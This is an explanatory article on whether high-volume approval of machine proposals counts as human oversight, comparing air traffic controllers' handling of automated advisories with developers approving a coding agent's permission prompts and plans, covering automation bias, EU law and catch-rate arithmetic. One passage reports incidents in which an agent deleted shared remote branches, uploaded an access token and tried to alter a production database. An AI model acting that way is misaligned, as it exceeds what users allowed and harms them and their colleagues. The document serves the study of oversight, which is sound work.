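# Whether approving machine-generated plans at high volume counts as human oversight

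## What air traffic controllers and users of AI agents are asked to approve

Human oversight of automated systems often takes the form of approval. Software proposes an action, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Someone who does this all day may approve several hundred proposals and reject only a few. The counts alone do not show whether that person is overseeing the machine, because someone who carefully checks sound proposals can leave the same record as someone who clicks without reading.

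For decades, air traffic control researchers have studied how people approve machine-generated plans, using software that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. Each suggestion, called an *advisory*, is a specific action, such as a new heading for one aircraft, which the controller may accept, modify or reject. More recently, the same arrangement has reached users of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

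Public assurances about AI in aviation rely on the same idea. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported the US transportation secretary's promise that AI would enter the national airspace gradually and stay under human oversight. Later that month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, launched an AI tool called SMART that advises on flight routes. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) noted that controllers keep the final decision. The FAA is now extending SMART to all 22 US control centers. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that 180 flights over Washington were rerouted with SMART in just under eight weeks, or between three and four a day. That is a low rate of decisions, and they concern congestion rather than aircraft about to come too close to each other.

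Software that resolves those close encounters was still not in operational service in 2025, according to the Delft doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025). Algorithms that compute solutions have existed for years, but they are very hard to certify because nobody can prove that the solutions are always safe. Researchers have therefore had to rely mostly on simulators to study how controllers handle such advice.

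### The controller's task

An en route controller manages aircraft during the high-altitude part of a flight, between the climb from one airport and the approach to the next. Authorities divide the airspace into sectors, and a small team works each one. At the Maastricht center, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Low Countries and northwestern Germany, two controllers work each sector. One talks to the pilots and has final authority over the sector, while the other coordinates with neighboring sectors. When a flight leaves the sector, the first controller tells its pilots to switch to the next sector's radio frequency.

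The controller's main tool is a radar display that shows the sector from above. Each aircraft appears as a symbol with a text label giving its present altitude, the altitude the controller has cleared it to, and whether it is climbing or descending. A line ahead of the symbol marks where the aircraft will be in one minute, and the controller can extend the line to two, four or eight minutes. The display shows altitude only as numbers in the labels, so the controller has to picture the vertical distances between aircraft.

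*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes the separation rule as a puck-shaped zone around each aircraft, with a radius of 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometers) and a vertical limit of 1,000 feet. Two aircraft may cross directly over one another with 1,000 feet between them, or share an altitude if they stay 5 nautical miles apart. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US rulebook, sets the same 5 miles for most en route traffic below 60,000 feet and allows 3 miles in some lower airspace with good surveillance.

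A *conflict* is a predicted loss of the required distance between aircraft. It appears on the controller's screen before the aircraft are in danger, and the controller has minutes to prevent it. An airliner at cruising speed covers roughly 40 nautical miles in five minutes, so two airliners flying head-on from 80 nautical miles apart would meet in that time.

Controllers usually look for conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time. According to de Rooij, they first compare altitudes, which rules out most pairs, then check whether the remaining tracks converge, and finally work out whether both aircraft will reach the crossing point at the same time. Climbing and descending flights take more effort because they pass through other aircraft's altitudes and their paths are harder to extrapolate. At Maastricht, one software alert marks pairs that it predicts will lose separation within four, six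 or eight minutes, depending on the controller's setting, and a last-resort alert flashes two minutes before the predicted loss.

To resolve a conflict, the controller can turn one of the aircraft or change its altitude or speed. Speed changes are less common at cruising altitude, where an aircraft can fly only within a narrow range of speeds. Often the controller recalls a routine solution for that kind of crossing, but sometimes it is better to wait and see whether the conflict goes away. Several safe solutions may exist for the same pair of aircraft, and some are better than others. A turn may add distance, a descent takes the aircraft away from its efficient altitude, and either can move it toward a third aircraft. A controller who judges an advisory therefore has to consider whether it is a good solution as well as whether it is safe.

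### One advisory from detection to pilot

*Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation from August 2012. When a controller asked for help with a conflict, such as two airliners on crossing tracks at the same altitude, a tool computed a solution.

1. **Detection and display.** The software predicts the loss of separation. A number, the time remaining, appears in the first line of each aircraft's label, and the pair appears as a row in a conflict list.
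2. **Assessment.** The controller looks at the situation and can call up both routes and the point where they come too close.
3. **Request.** Where the controller clicks tells the software what kind of answer to look for. Clicking an aircraft's altitude asks for a change of altitude for that aircraft, and another spot on its label asks for a turn. Clicking the time remaining names the aircraft to move but leaves the maneuver open. Clicking the row in the conflict list leaves everything to the software.
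4. **Proposal.** The algorithm searches for a path free of conflicts and displays it. It treats the controller's preference as a wish rather than a rule, and in dense traffic it may report that it found nothing.
5. **Inspection.** The controller reviews the proposal and implements, modifies or cancels it.
6. **Transmission.** An aircraft with a digital data link receives the instruction as a message. For any other aircraft the controller reads it out over the radio.

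Any oversight has to happen when the controller inspects the advisory. The controller has to check whether the new path clears the other aircraft, whether it fits the plan for the rest of the sector, and whether the data behind it agree with the radar picture. An advisory calculated from a wrong position report can still look reasonable.

In this design, the controller looks at the conflict before any advice appears, and may ignore the tool and solve the problem alone. Other designs show advice without a request, so the controller may see the problem and the proposed solution at the same time. The controller approves the advice with the same click in both designs, but the thinking beforehand can be very different.

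### One coding task, with prompts and a plan

Suppose a software developer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program's code. Some branches are only on the developer's machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues may share. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Manual mode can read project files and run read-only commands without asking. Before it deletes a branch, it shows a *permission prompt*, a request to approve one action before it runs, and waits for the developer's answer. Most file edits, shell commands and network connections also bring up a prompt, so a large task produces many.

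The request about branches comes from Anthropic's internal log of incidents. The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the developer may have meant only the local copies. Other entries include an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and an attempt to alter a live production database. An approval prompt would have shown the developer the delete command, but it would have helped only if the developer noticed that the command affected the shared server.

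The developer could instead begin in plan mode. The agent then explores the code and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the source until the developer agrees. This is *plan approval*, a request to approve intended work before it begins. The approval screen offers three main answers: go ahead with automatic review of later actions, go ahead but ask about each edit, or keep planning. The developer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a coding agent that also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

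Permission prompts and plans expose different mistakes. A permission prompt shows the exact command just before it runs, with little explanation of its purpose. A plan gives the purpose and order of the work, but most of the commands have not been written yet. "Delete branches that nobody uses" is sensible in a plan, but the command written later may delete a branch that a colleague needs. With permission prompts, a developer can approve twenty harmless edits one by one without noticing that they add up to an unwanted redesign. An air traffic advisory is closer to a permission prompt than to a plan, since it names one aircraft and one maneuver.

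Many Claude Code users now see few permission prompts. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start by default in auto mode, where a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. Prompts return in some cases, such as when the developer has set a rule that requires one or the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. A developer who approves a plan and chooses auto mode may make no further decisions until the work is finished. Anthropic warns against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations.

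### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Engineers use *levels of automation* to describe how much a machine does on its own. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applies a ten-level scale to controllers' decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Approval falls in the middle of the scale, where the levels differ most in what happens if the person doesn't respond.

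| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The action does not happen |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | The action does not happen |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

Under *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person agrees, as at level 5. A permission prompt in Manual mode works this way, and so does an advisory that requires the controller's acceptance. If the person doesn't respond, a coding agent waits, but two aircraft in conflict keep flying toward each other.

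Under *management by exception*, the machine acts unless a person objects, as at level 6. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to factory management, where Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that managers should see only condensed reports with the exceptions already marked. They object that lists of levels leave out how a supervisor decides when to step in. A supervisor who waits gets more evidence that something is wrong but has less time to fix it.

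European planners intend to move from requiring a controller's consent to letting software act unless the controller intervenes. The official master plan, as de Rooij summarizes it, expects that by 2035 software will propose the best solution for a controller to validate. At higher levels of automation, the software no longer needs that approval. The National Research Council had recommended keeping decisions with uncertain and risky outcomes at the lower levels. It included instructions sent to aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them incorrectly.

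Claude Code's auto mode does not fit the scale well. For most actions, the developer neither consents nor gets a set time to object, and another model, rather than the developer, now has the power to block the action.

### Automation bias and vigilance decrement

Two terms from psychology name ways in which a person who formally has the last word can fail to use it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough against other evidence. For example, a controller might accept a suggested turn without looking for a third aircraft in its path, even though the display shows one. Relying on a good tool is a bias only when the user gives its advice more weight than the available evidence supports.

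*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare events as the time spent watching for them grows. A person may miss a clearly visible event that they might have caught at the start of the watch. Automation bias, by contrast, can cause an error in the first decision of a shift. The National Research Council put monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events first in its list of controllers' weak points, and a wrong proposal from a machine that is nearly always right is such an event.

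## When an approval counts as oversight and what an approval rate can show

Because of automation bias and vigilance decrement, clicking "approve" does not by itself make someone an overseer. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed further conditions, which overlap a good deal. The person needs access to the relevant evidence, time to look at it, the competence to judge it, the power to stop the action, and the willingness to use that power.

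### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would avert it.
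- **Self-control:** the person can choose that action and carry it through, which someone badly short of sleep may not manage.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Under this definition, oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough for a particular job.

Suppose an advisory would turn an airliner into the path of a third aircraft. The controller has causal power only if rejecting the advisory stops the instruction from reaching the pilot. A stop button that doesn't work gives the controller what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access depends on the display showing the third aircraft and the controller taking it in.

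Competence and time also affect whether a reviewer meets the conditions, though neither is on the list. A competent reviewer is more likely to understand the situation and to use the available powers well. Time pressure makes both less likely. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if the chance to overrule the machine lasts only a moment, the reviewer loses causal power as well. The same person can therefore meet the conditions for one proposal and fail them for the next. A controller may study one advisory closely and approve another a minute later while talking to a pilot.

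Some of the same researchers later joined a larger group that turned these conditions into a template for organizations in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the reviewer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and must be able to do so in the time available and without unacceptable drawbacks.

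This breakdown helps locate a failure. In the case of the deleted remote branches, a developer who skimmed a permission prompt would have failed to notice the cue. Another might have read every word but misinterpreted the cue because they didn't know that colleagues used those branches.

Air traffic control is one of four domains for which Gaube and colleagues fill in the template. In their example, the controller compares the software's output with other sources, such as the flight strips that record each aircraft's details. Before deciding on a recommendation, the controller can check it with someone else, such as a pilot or supervisor. In serious cases the controller can switch off part of the software or call technical staff. Supervisors watch the load across sectors and can split a busy one. Developers study logs of accepted and rejected recommendations to find faults in the algorithm.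 Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor among the ways this oversight can fail.

The researchers based the example on their knowledge of the field rather than on observing a control room, so it describes what oversight could consist of but is not evidence of how well it works. It also counts every decision to accept or override a suggestion as oversight activity, so a controller who accepts without looking has still carried out oversight activity. But Gaube and colleagues judge whether oversight is *effective* by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which cannot be determined from the click alone.

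### When reviewers have the power but don't use it

People's willingness to overrule a machine depends heavily on their employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in which people had the formal power to overrule a machine but rarely used it well. In one case, a Polish system sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisors could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

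In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued. They had the power to stop a notice and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to do so, but they had no reason to put accuracy ahead of output.

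A rule meant to strengthen accountability can discourage reviewers from rejecting plans. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a doubtful output pass if they expect trouble explaining themselves. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a page of explanation, reviewers will approve some plans to avoid writing it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, raised a more basic objection in 1983, which EDPS quotes. Organizations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only in general terms whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, and called the monitoring task impossible.

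This objection is strongest where checking an answer means redoing the calculation, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. A controller who can't work out the most efficient conflict-free route through thirty aircraft may still see that a proposed turn crosses another flight's path. Deciding whether the turn is the best available is much closer to the task Bainbridge described. So a controller may be a real check on safety but only a weak one on efficiency.

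### Meaningful human control

Philosophers came to a related question through the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for harm done by a machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for AI systems in general. Under the *tracking* condition, the system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the original examples include pilots using collision avoidance systems.

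Neither condition mentions approval. A system could respond to the right reasons because its designers built it well, without anyone approving individual actions. A person could also approve every action a system takes without affecting what it responds to.

Tracking means that a system would have behaved differently if the relevant reasons had been different. A reviewer meets this condition if they would have refused the proposal had it been dangerous. A thousand approvals of sound proposals don't show whether the reviewer would refuse a dangerous one. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops, is much better evidence.

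Even a reviewer with a good catch rate can miss problems that don't show up in any single approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents a distinction that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew between reasons close to an action and more distant ones. The intention to send a particular draft is close to the action, while a longer-term goal that the draft should serve is more distant. An agent can follow every close intention perfectly and still fail to serve the distant goals. For example, a developer might approve twenty harmless edits that add up to an unwanted redesign, even though no single approval was a mistake.

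### The legal tests

European law has two relevant tests. The newer one is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after an amendment in July 2026. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
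- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Most of these requirements correspond to the philosophers' conditions. Sterz and colleagues match the requirements about understanding to epistemic access, and those about overriding and stopping to causal power and self-control. They add that Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Almost nothing in the law corresponds to willingness, since the law deals with what people do rather than what they intend.

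They also criticize Article 14 for its uneven level of detail. A stop button is a concrete requirement, while "understand the limitations" could mean many things. They find it odd that automation bias is the only bias listed, since reviewers are subject to many others. That provision is also weak because a reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still fall into it.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its most specific rule on how to review applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

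These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, postponed from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety rules, they take effect on 2 August 2028. The Act's oversight duty covers only systems classed as high-risk, so a coding agent does not fall under it just because it has an approval button.

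The older test, already in force, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with a few exceptions. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, a body that advised the EU on data protection, states that an organization cannot avoid this prohibition by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. If the employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

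Human involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared. The GDPR rule protects individuals from decisions about them, so it does not govern an aircraft's heading or the deletion of a branch. But it is a more demanding general test of whether a review is real than Article 14 of the AI Act, because it concerns what the reviewer does as well as what the system makes possible.

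An outsider still has to tell a token review from a real one. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS presents as a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but officers who studied every case carefully would also have often agreed with a reasonably accurate tool. The Polish and Australian cases are more convincing because they include evidence about workloads, instructions and targets.

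### Two reviewers and 10,000 actions

A made-up example shows how little we can learn from an approval rate. An AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous and the rest safe. Reviewer A catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 1% of the safe ones. Reviewer B catches 10% and wrongly refuses 2.9%.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 0 | 45 | 5 |
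| Dangerous actions approved | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Safe actions refused | 0 | about 100 | about 289 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Chance that an approved action is dangerous | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.46% |

About one in 216 of the actions Reviewer B approves is dangerous, hardly better than the one in 200 with no review. For Reviewer A, the figure is about one in 1,970, even though A has the higher approval rate and looks less strict.

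The reason is that dangerous actions are rare. If *p* is the share of proposals that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of safe proposals that the reviewer refuses, then:

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

chance that an approved action is dangerous = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ approval rate

When *p* is 0.5%, a reviewer who goes from catching no unsafe actions to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. Refusing an extra 1% of the safe actions lowers it by almost a full point. The approval rate in this example therefore mostly reflects how often a reviewer refuses safe actions.

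An approval rate can show that a reviewer missed dangerous actions, but only if one knows roughly how many there were. If 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous and a reviewer approved 9,990, the reviewer refused only ten and must have missed at least 40 dangerous ones. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests and refuse 7%. If 0.5% of the requests were dangerous (a figure chosen only for illustration), there would be fourteen refusals for every dangerous request, so the users could have caught all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

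The approval rate also changes with the quality of the agent. If the agent gets worse and proposes 500 dangerous actions instead of 50, Reviewer A, working exactly as before, approves 9,455 instead of about 9,855. Of those approvals, 50 are for dangerous actions, as many as would have gone through with the better agent and no reviewer. A manager who saw only the lower approval rate might think that A had become more careful.

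EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests tracking both how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. In the two-reviewer example, B overrides twice as often as A but detects a ninth as many dangerous actions, so an organization needs the second number. The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because someone who refused 90% of all actions at random would match A's catch rate but also refuse 8,955 safe actions.

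False rejections are a nuisance in coding and can be worse in air traffic control. When a controller refuses a sound advisory, the two aircraft are still in conflict, and the controller has less time to find another solution.

Measuring a catch rate is harder than counting clicks, because someone has to find the dangerous actions that the reviewer approved. One way is to audit a sample of the log, and EDPS gives 10% as an example. A random tenth of B's approvals would contain four or five dangerous actions on average, and the chance that it would contain none is less than 1%. For a random tenth of A's approvals, that chance is about 59%. An audit of that size would therefore usually expose B, but it could not measure A's catch rate precisely. It also depends on the auditor recognizing a dangerous action on sight.

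Another way is to plant known errors, which the EDPS recommends doing regularly where it can't cause harm. Of 20 planted dangerous actions, A would stop about 18 and B about two. This test needs far fewer items, but its result applies to real work only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers can't tell they are being tested.

### How much checking fits into an hour

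A reviewer who receives 120 items an hour has an average of 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the reviewer can check at most 40 items an hour, a third of the total, and only if the other 80 take no time. If clicking through each unchecked item takes five seconds, the number of proper checks falls to about 35. A controller who also has to talk to pilots has less time for checking.

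This limits the catch rate. If a proper check finds 90% of dangerous items and a quick click finds none, a reviewer who properly checks a random third of the items will catch about 30% of the dangerous ones. Skill and motivation can't raise that figure much unless checks become faster, fewer items arrive or more reviewers share the work.

How long a proper check takes depends on the question. In an example from EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offense. A developer can see in a moment that a command deletes something, but may need several minutes to find out whether anyone still needs it. An organization that measures only the quicker kind of check will set its quotas too high. EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during review, though it leaves the numbers to the organization.

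Sorting items by risk can raise the share of dangerous items caught without making the reviewer work faster. Software or a simple rule picks out the 40 items an hour that most need attention, and the rest go through without a human check. The overall catch rate is then the share of dangerous items that reach the reviewer, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. If sorting sends 95% of the dangerous items to the reviewer, who catches 90% of them, the overall rate is about 86%, compared with 30% for random checks.

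The gain depends on having a quick way to spot signs of danger before the full check begins. Coding agents offer a few such signs, since a command that only reads files is usually less risky than one that deletes them or sends data elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues mention a similar idea for hiring, where a tool could set aside applicants whom the AI had clearly assessed fairly, leaving the human reviewer fewer cases. They also describe classifiers that produce a set of answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several.

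Sorting doesn't help if the dangerous items look ordinary. If an advisory is calculated from a wrong position report, sorting software that uses the same report may classify it as safe. The advisory would then skip review, though a controller might have caught the error by comparing the advisory with another source. The sorter is the safeguard for every item that skips review, so its misses need to be measured.

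### What the reviewer adds to other safeguards

A reviewer's value therefore depends on four things: the catch rate, the false rejections, the time available for each item, and how much danger the reviewer removes that other safeguards would have missed. The last is easy to overlook because testing a reviewer alone also counts catches that other safeguards would have made.

Suppose an automatic filter blocks 40 of the 50 dangerous actions in the example before a person sees them. Reviewer A, who stops 45 when working alone, could then stop at most the remaining ten, and might stop only five if the filter blocks the obvious cases and leaves the ones that A also tends to miss. Reviewer B would stop between none and five of the remaining ten, and would still refuse about 289 safe actions.

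## Simulator trials that recorded what controllers did with automated advice

A simulator can log every advisory a controller receives and how the controller responds. In the trials that published such counts, controllers accepted between 46% and 95% of the advice. Unlike some experiments on faulty automation, these trials did not include deliberately dangerous advice, so they show how often controllers approved advice but not how often they would catch a dangerous error. Some trials also recorded how long controllers took to answer, what they did after refusing advice, and how they had solved the same conflict on their own, which helps explain the approval rates.

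### Advice that controllers asked for

In NASA's 2012 simulation, controllers saw automated advice only when they requested it. Homola and colleagues analyzed six 40-minute runs in which five radar controllers worked neighboring high-altitude sectors modeled on the airspace around Cleveland. The controllers were current or recently retired front-line managers from US control centers. Traffic was about 50% heavier than normal, and only half the aircraft had a data link.

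The software detected 727 different conflicts. Some appeared on more than one controller's screen, so controllers had 1,073 opportunities to ask for help. They used the resolver, the tool that computes a complete solution, in 22% of those cases. Of their 354 requests, 72 produced nothing because the algorithm could not find a solution within its limits. After removing accidental clicks and similar cases, the researchers studied 258 solutions. Controllers implemented 118 (46%) and rejected the other 140. That works out at about 13 solutions an hour for each controller, or one every four to five minutes.

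The number of rejections surprised the researchers, who then looked for what the rejected solutions had in common. Three factors made a noticeable difference. Controllers rejected 74% of the solutions for aircraft they had to instruct by radio, compared with 47% for aircraft with a data link. They rejected 75% of the solutions that would have moved an aircraft under another controller's responsibility, compared with 51% for their own aircraft. They also rejected 67% of the solutions when the predicted loss of separation was outside their sector, compared with 45% when it was inside. Several other factors, such as whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, made no noticeable difference.

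All three differences have more to do with work and responsibility than with safety. If an aircraft had no data link, the controller had to read out the instruction and then enter the new route by hand. Controllers had to coordinate with a colleague before moving that colleague's aircraft. They could leave a conflict beyond the sector boundary to the next sector.

Homola and colleagues also reviewed all 140 rejections using video, voice recordings and flight paths. After rejecting the advice, controllers most often tried a solution for the other aircraft in the pair. The next most common responses were to use the other kind of maneuver, typically a change of altitude when the tool had suggested a turn, and to leave the conflict unresolved until the aircraft passed to another controller. Some controllers gave the same kind of instruction as the tool but changed the details, such as turning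 the aircraft left instead of right. These instructions were logged as rejections, although the advice may have helped.

The controllers liked the tool. They rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and all five ranked it first or second among the tools they had. They requested solutions at a steady rate of about 43 per run, even in the sectors with the most rejections. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", requesting a solution to see how a path would interact with the surrounding traffic before deciding for themselves. If so, many of the rejections came from controllers who were paying close attention.

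The trial had only five controllers, so individual habits strongly affected the results. One controller used the resolver for 6% of the conflicts on the screen and another for 34%. One mostly accepted its solutions, while another mostly rejected them. The trial also can't show whether reviewing the advice made traffic safer. Aircraft lost separation 15 times, and controllers had tried the resolver in two of those cases. In one, the alert came less than a minute before separation was lost, and in the other, the tool failed to find a solution three times in a row.

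### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers had resisted earlier software for solving conflicts, possibly because it solved them differently from how controllers do. The European research project MUFASA therefore tested *conformal advisories*, which match the way a particular controller would have solved the conflict. The researchers had no algorithm that could imitate individual controllers, so they used recordings.

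*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in detail. The participants were sixteen controllers from the Shannon center in Ireland. Twelve worked en route traffic, three were finishing their en route training and one worked in a tower. They averaged two and a half years of experience. In the first week they solved conflicts by hand in short traffic scenarios. The researchers reused each scenario in four versions, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that the controllers would not notice the repetition.

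After two weeks of preparation, the same controllers came back and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked. In interviews afterward, the controllers said they had not recognized their own solutions.

Each advisory appeared without being requested, with a beep and a box containing accept and reject buttons. The controller had 15 seconds to answer. A colored ring around the aircraft showed the proposed heading or speed and marked the headings that would lead to a conflict, so a quick safety check was fairly easy. All aircraft had to stay at the same altitude. This made the task simpler than real work and ruled out altitude changes, which many controllers prefer, according to some of the research reviewed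 in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025).

Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8%. They accepted 75.0% of the solutions they had chosen themselves a few weeks earlier and 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions. Accounts differ slightly on how many of their own solutions they rejected. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 of 256 (23.8%), while Westin gives 64 (25%), which fits the other totals.

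Westin offers several possible explanations. Controllers may be inconsistent, solving the same conflict differently from one month to the next. They may dislike advice from anyone, whether a machine or a colleague. Some may have learned from the first round and come to think their earlier solution was poor. None of these explanations requires the controller to have found a fault in the advice.

The researchers had told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. The decision therefore depended largely on preference rather than safety. All 175 refusals in the experiment were false rejections, since the advice was sound, but a controller who saw a neater turn had good reason to refuse.

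Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the more complex scenarios, which had busier traffic, and 57.0% in the simpler ones. Westin's interpretation is that controllers accepted more advisories under time pressure because they did not fully evaluate them. Several controllers said afterward that they had felt driven by the display and had cut their assessment short when the workload was high. However, the complex scenarios also contained different conflicts from the simple ones, and some conflicts may have had more obvious solutions, which could also explain the difference.

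On average, controllers took 4.7 seconds to accept an advisory and 6.9 seconds to reject one. The simulator ran at four times normal speed, so an average acceptance took up about 19 seconds of simulated flight. The fastest response took 0.6 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to compare the proposed path with other traffic unless the controller had studied the conflict before the advice appeared.

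The experiment also compared management by consent, in which an advisory lapsed if the controller didn't answer within 15 seconds, with management by exception, in which the software then carried it out. The researchers found no difference and merged the two sets of results. The arrangements differed only after the time ran out, and controllers seldom let that happen. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a reviewer is too busy to respond, which is when the choice of arrangement matters most.

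### Nineteen acceptances out of twenty

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reasons behind the refusals. They ran simulations with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine still in training. Each controller first solved the same conflict four times by hand, mixed in with other scenarios. The two aircraft's tracks crossed at a right angle, a layout the researchers chose because it has no obvious solution. In the third week, the controllers met the conflict again with advice, half of it in their own style and half in a colleague's.

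The experienced controllers worked with an adviser that the researchers described as a human controller in some runs and as automation in others. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, and one refusal was too few to show whether the supposed source affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, however, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own way of working, even though the solutions were the same.

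The trainees used two versions of the display, one of which showed the space available for a maneuver more fully. They accepted 26 of 36 advisories (72%), and the display made no difference. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that matched someone else's. A difference of two advisories is too small to confirm the effect found in MUFASA.

Two of six respondents reported accepting advisories they did not agree with. (The paper lists only five experienced controllers, so either the number of respondents or the description of the group is off by one.) One participant said they followed all the suggestions because they had no reason to distrust them. Westin and colleagues suspect that the experienced group adopted a strategy of accepting every advisory.

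The evidence for this is mixed. The controllers also rated their agreement with each advisory, and the ratings were generally high, which suggests that much of the acceptance was sincere. But as in MUFASA, the researchers had promised that every advisory would solve the conflict. A controller who believed that and saw a workable turn on the screen had little reason to refuse it. Accepting everything was sensible in this experiment, but it would be a dangerous habit in a control room where some of the advice could be wrong.

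The follow-up also measured how consistent controllers were. Seven of the 14 always turned the aircraft they had picked so that it passed behind the other, and four always sent it in front. The remaining three did each twice. But only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers therefore look less consistent when their solutions are compared in more detail. An advisory can match a controller's usual approach and still pick a different aircraft, or turn it in a different direction, than the controller would. Westin and colleagues think this variation could explain why the Irish controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, although they say MUFASA may also have defined a matching solution incorrectly.

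### Adjusting advice and explaining it

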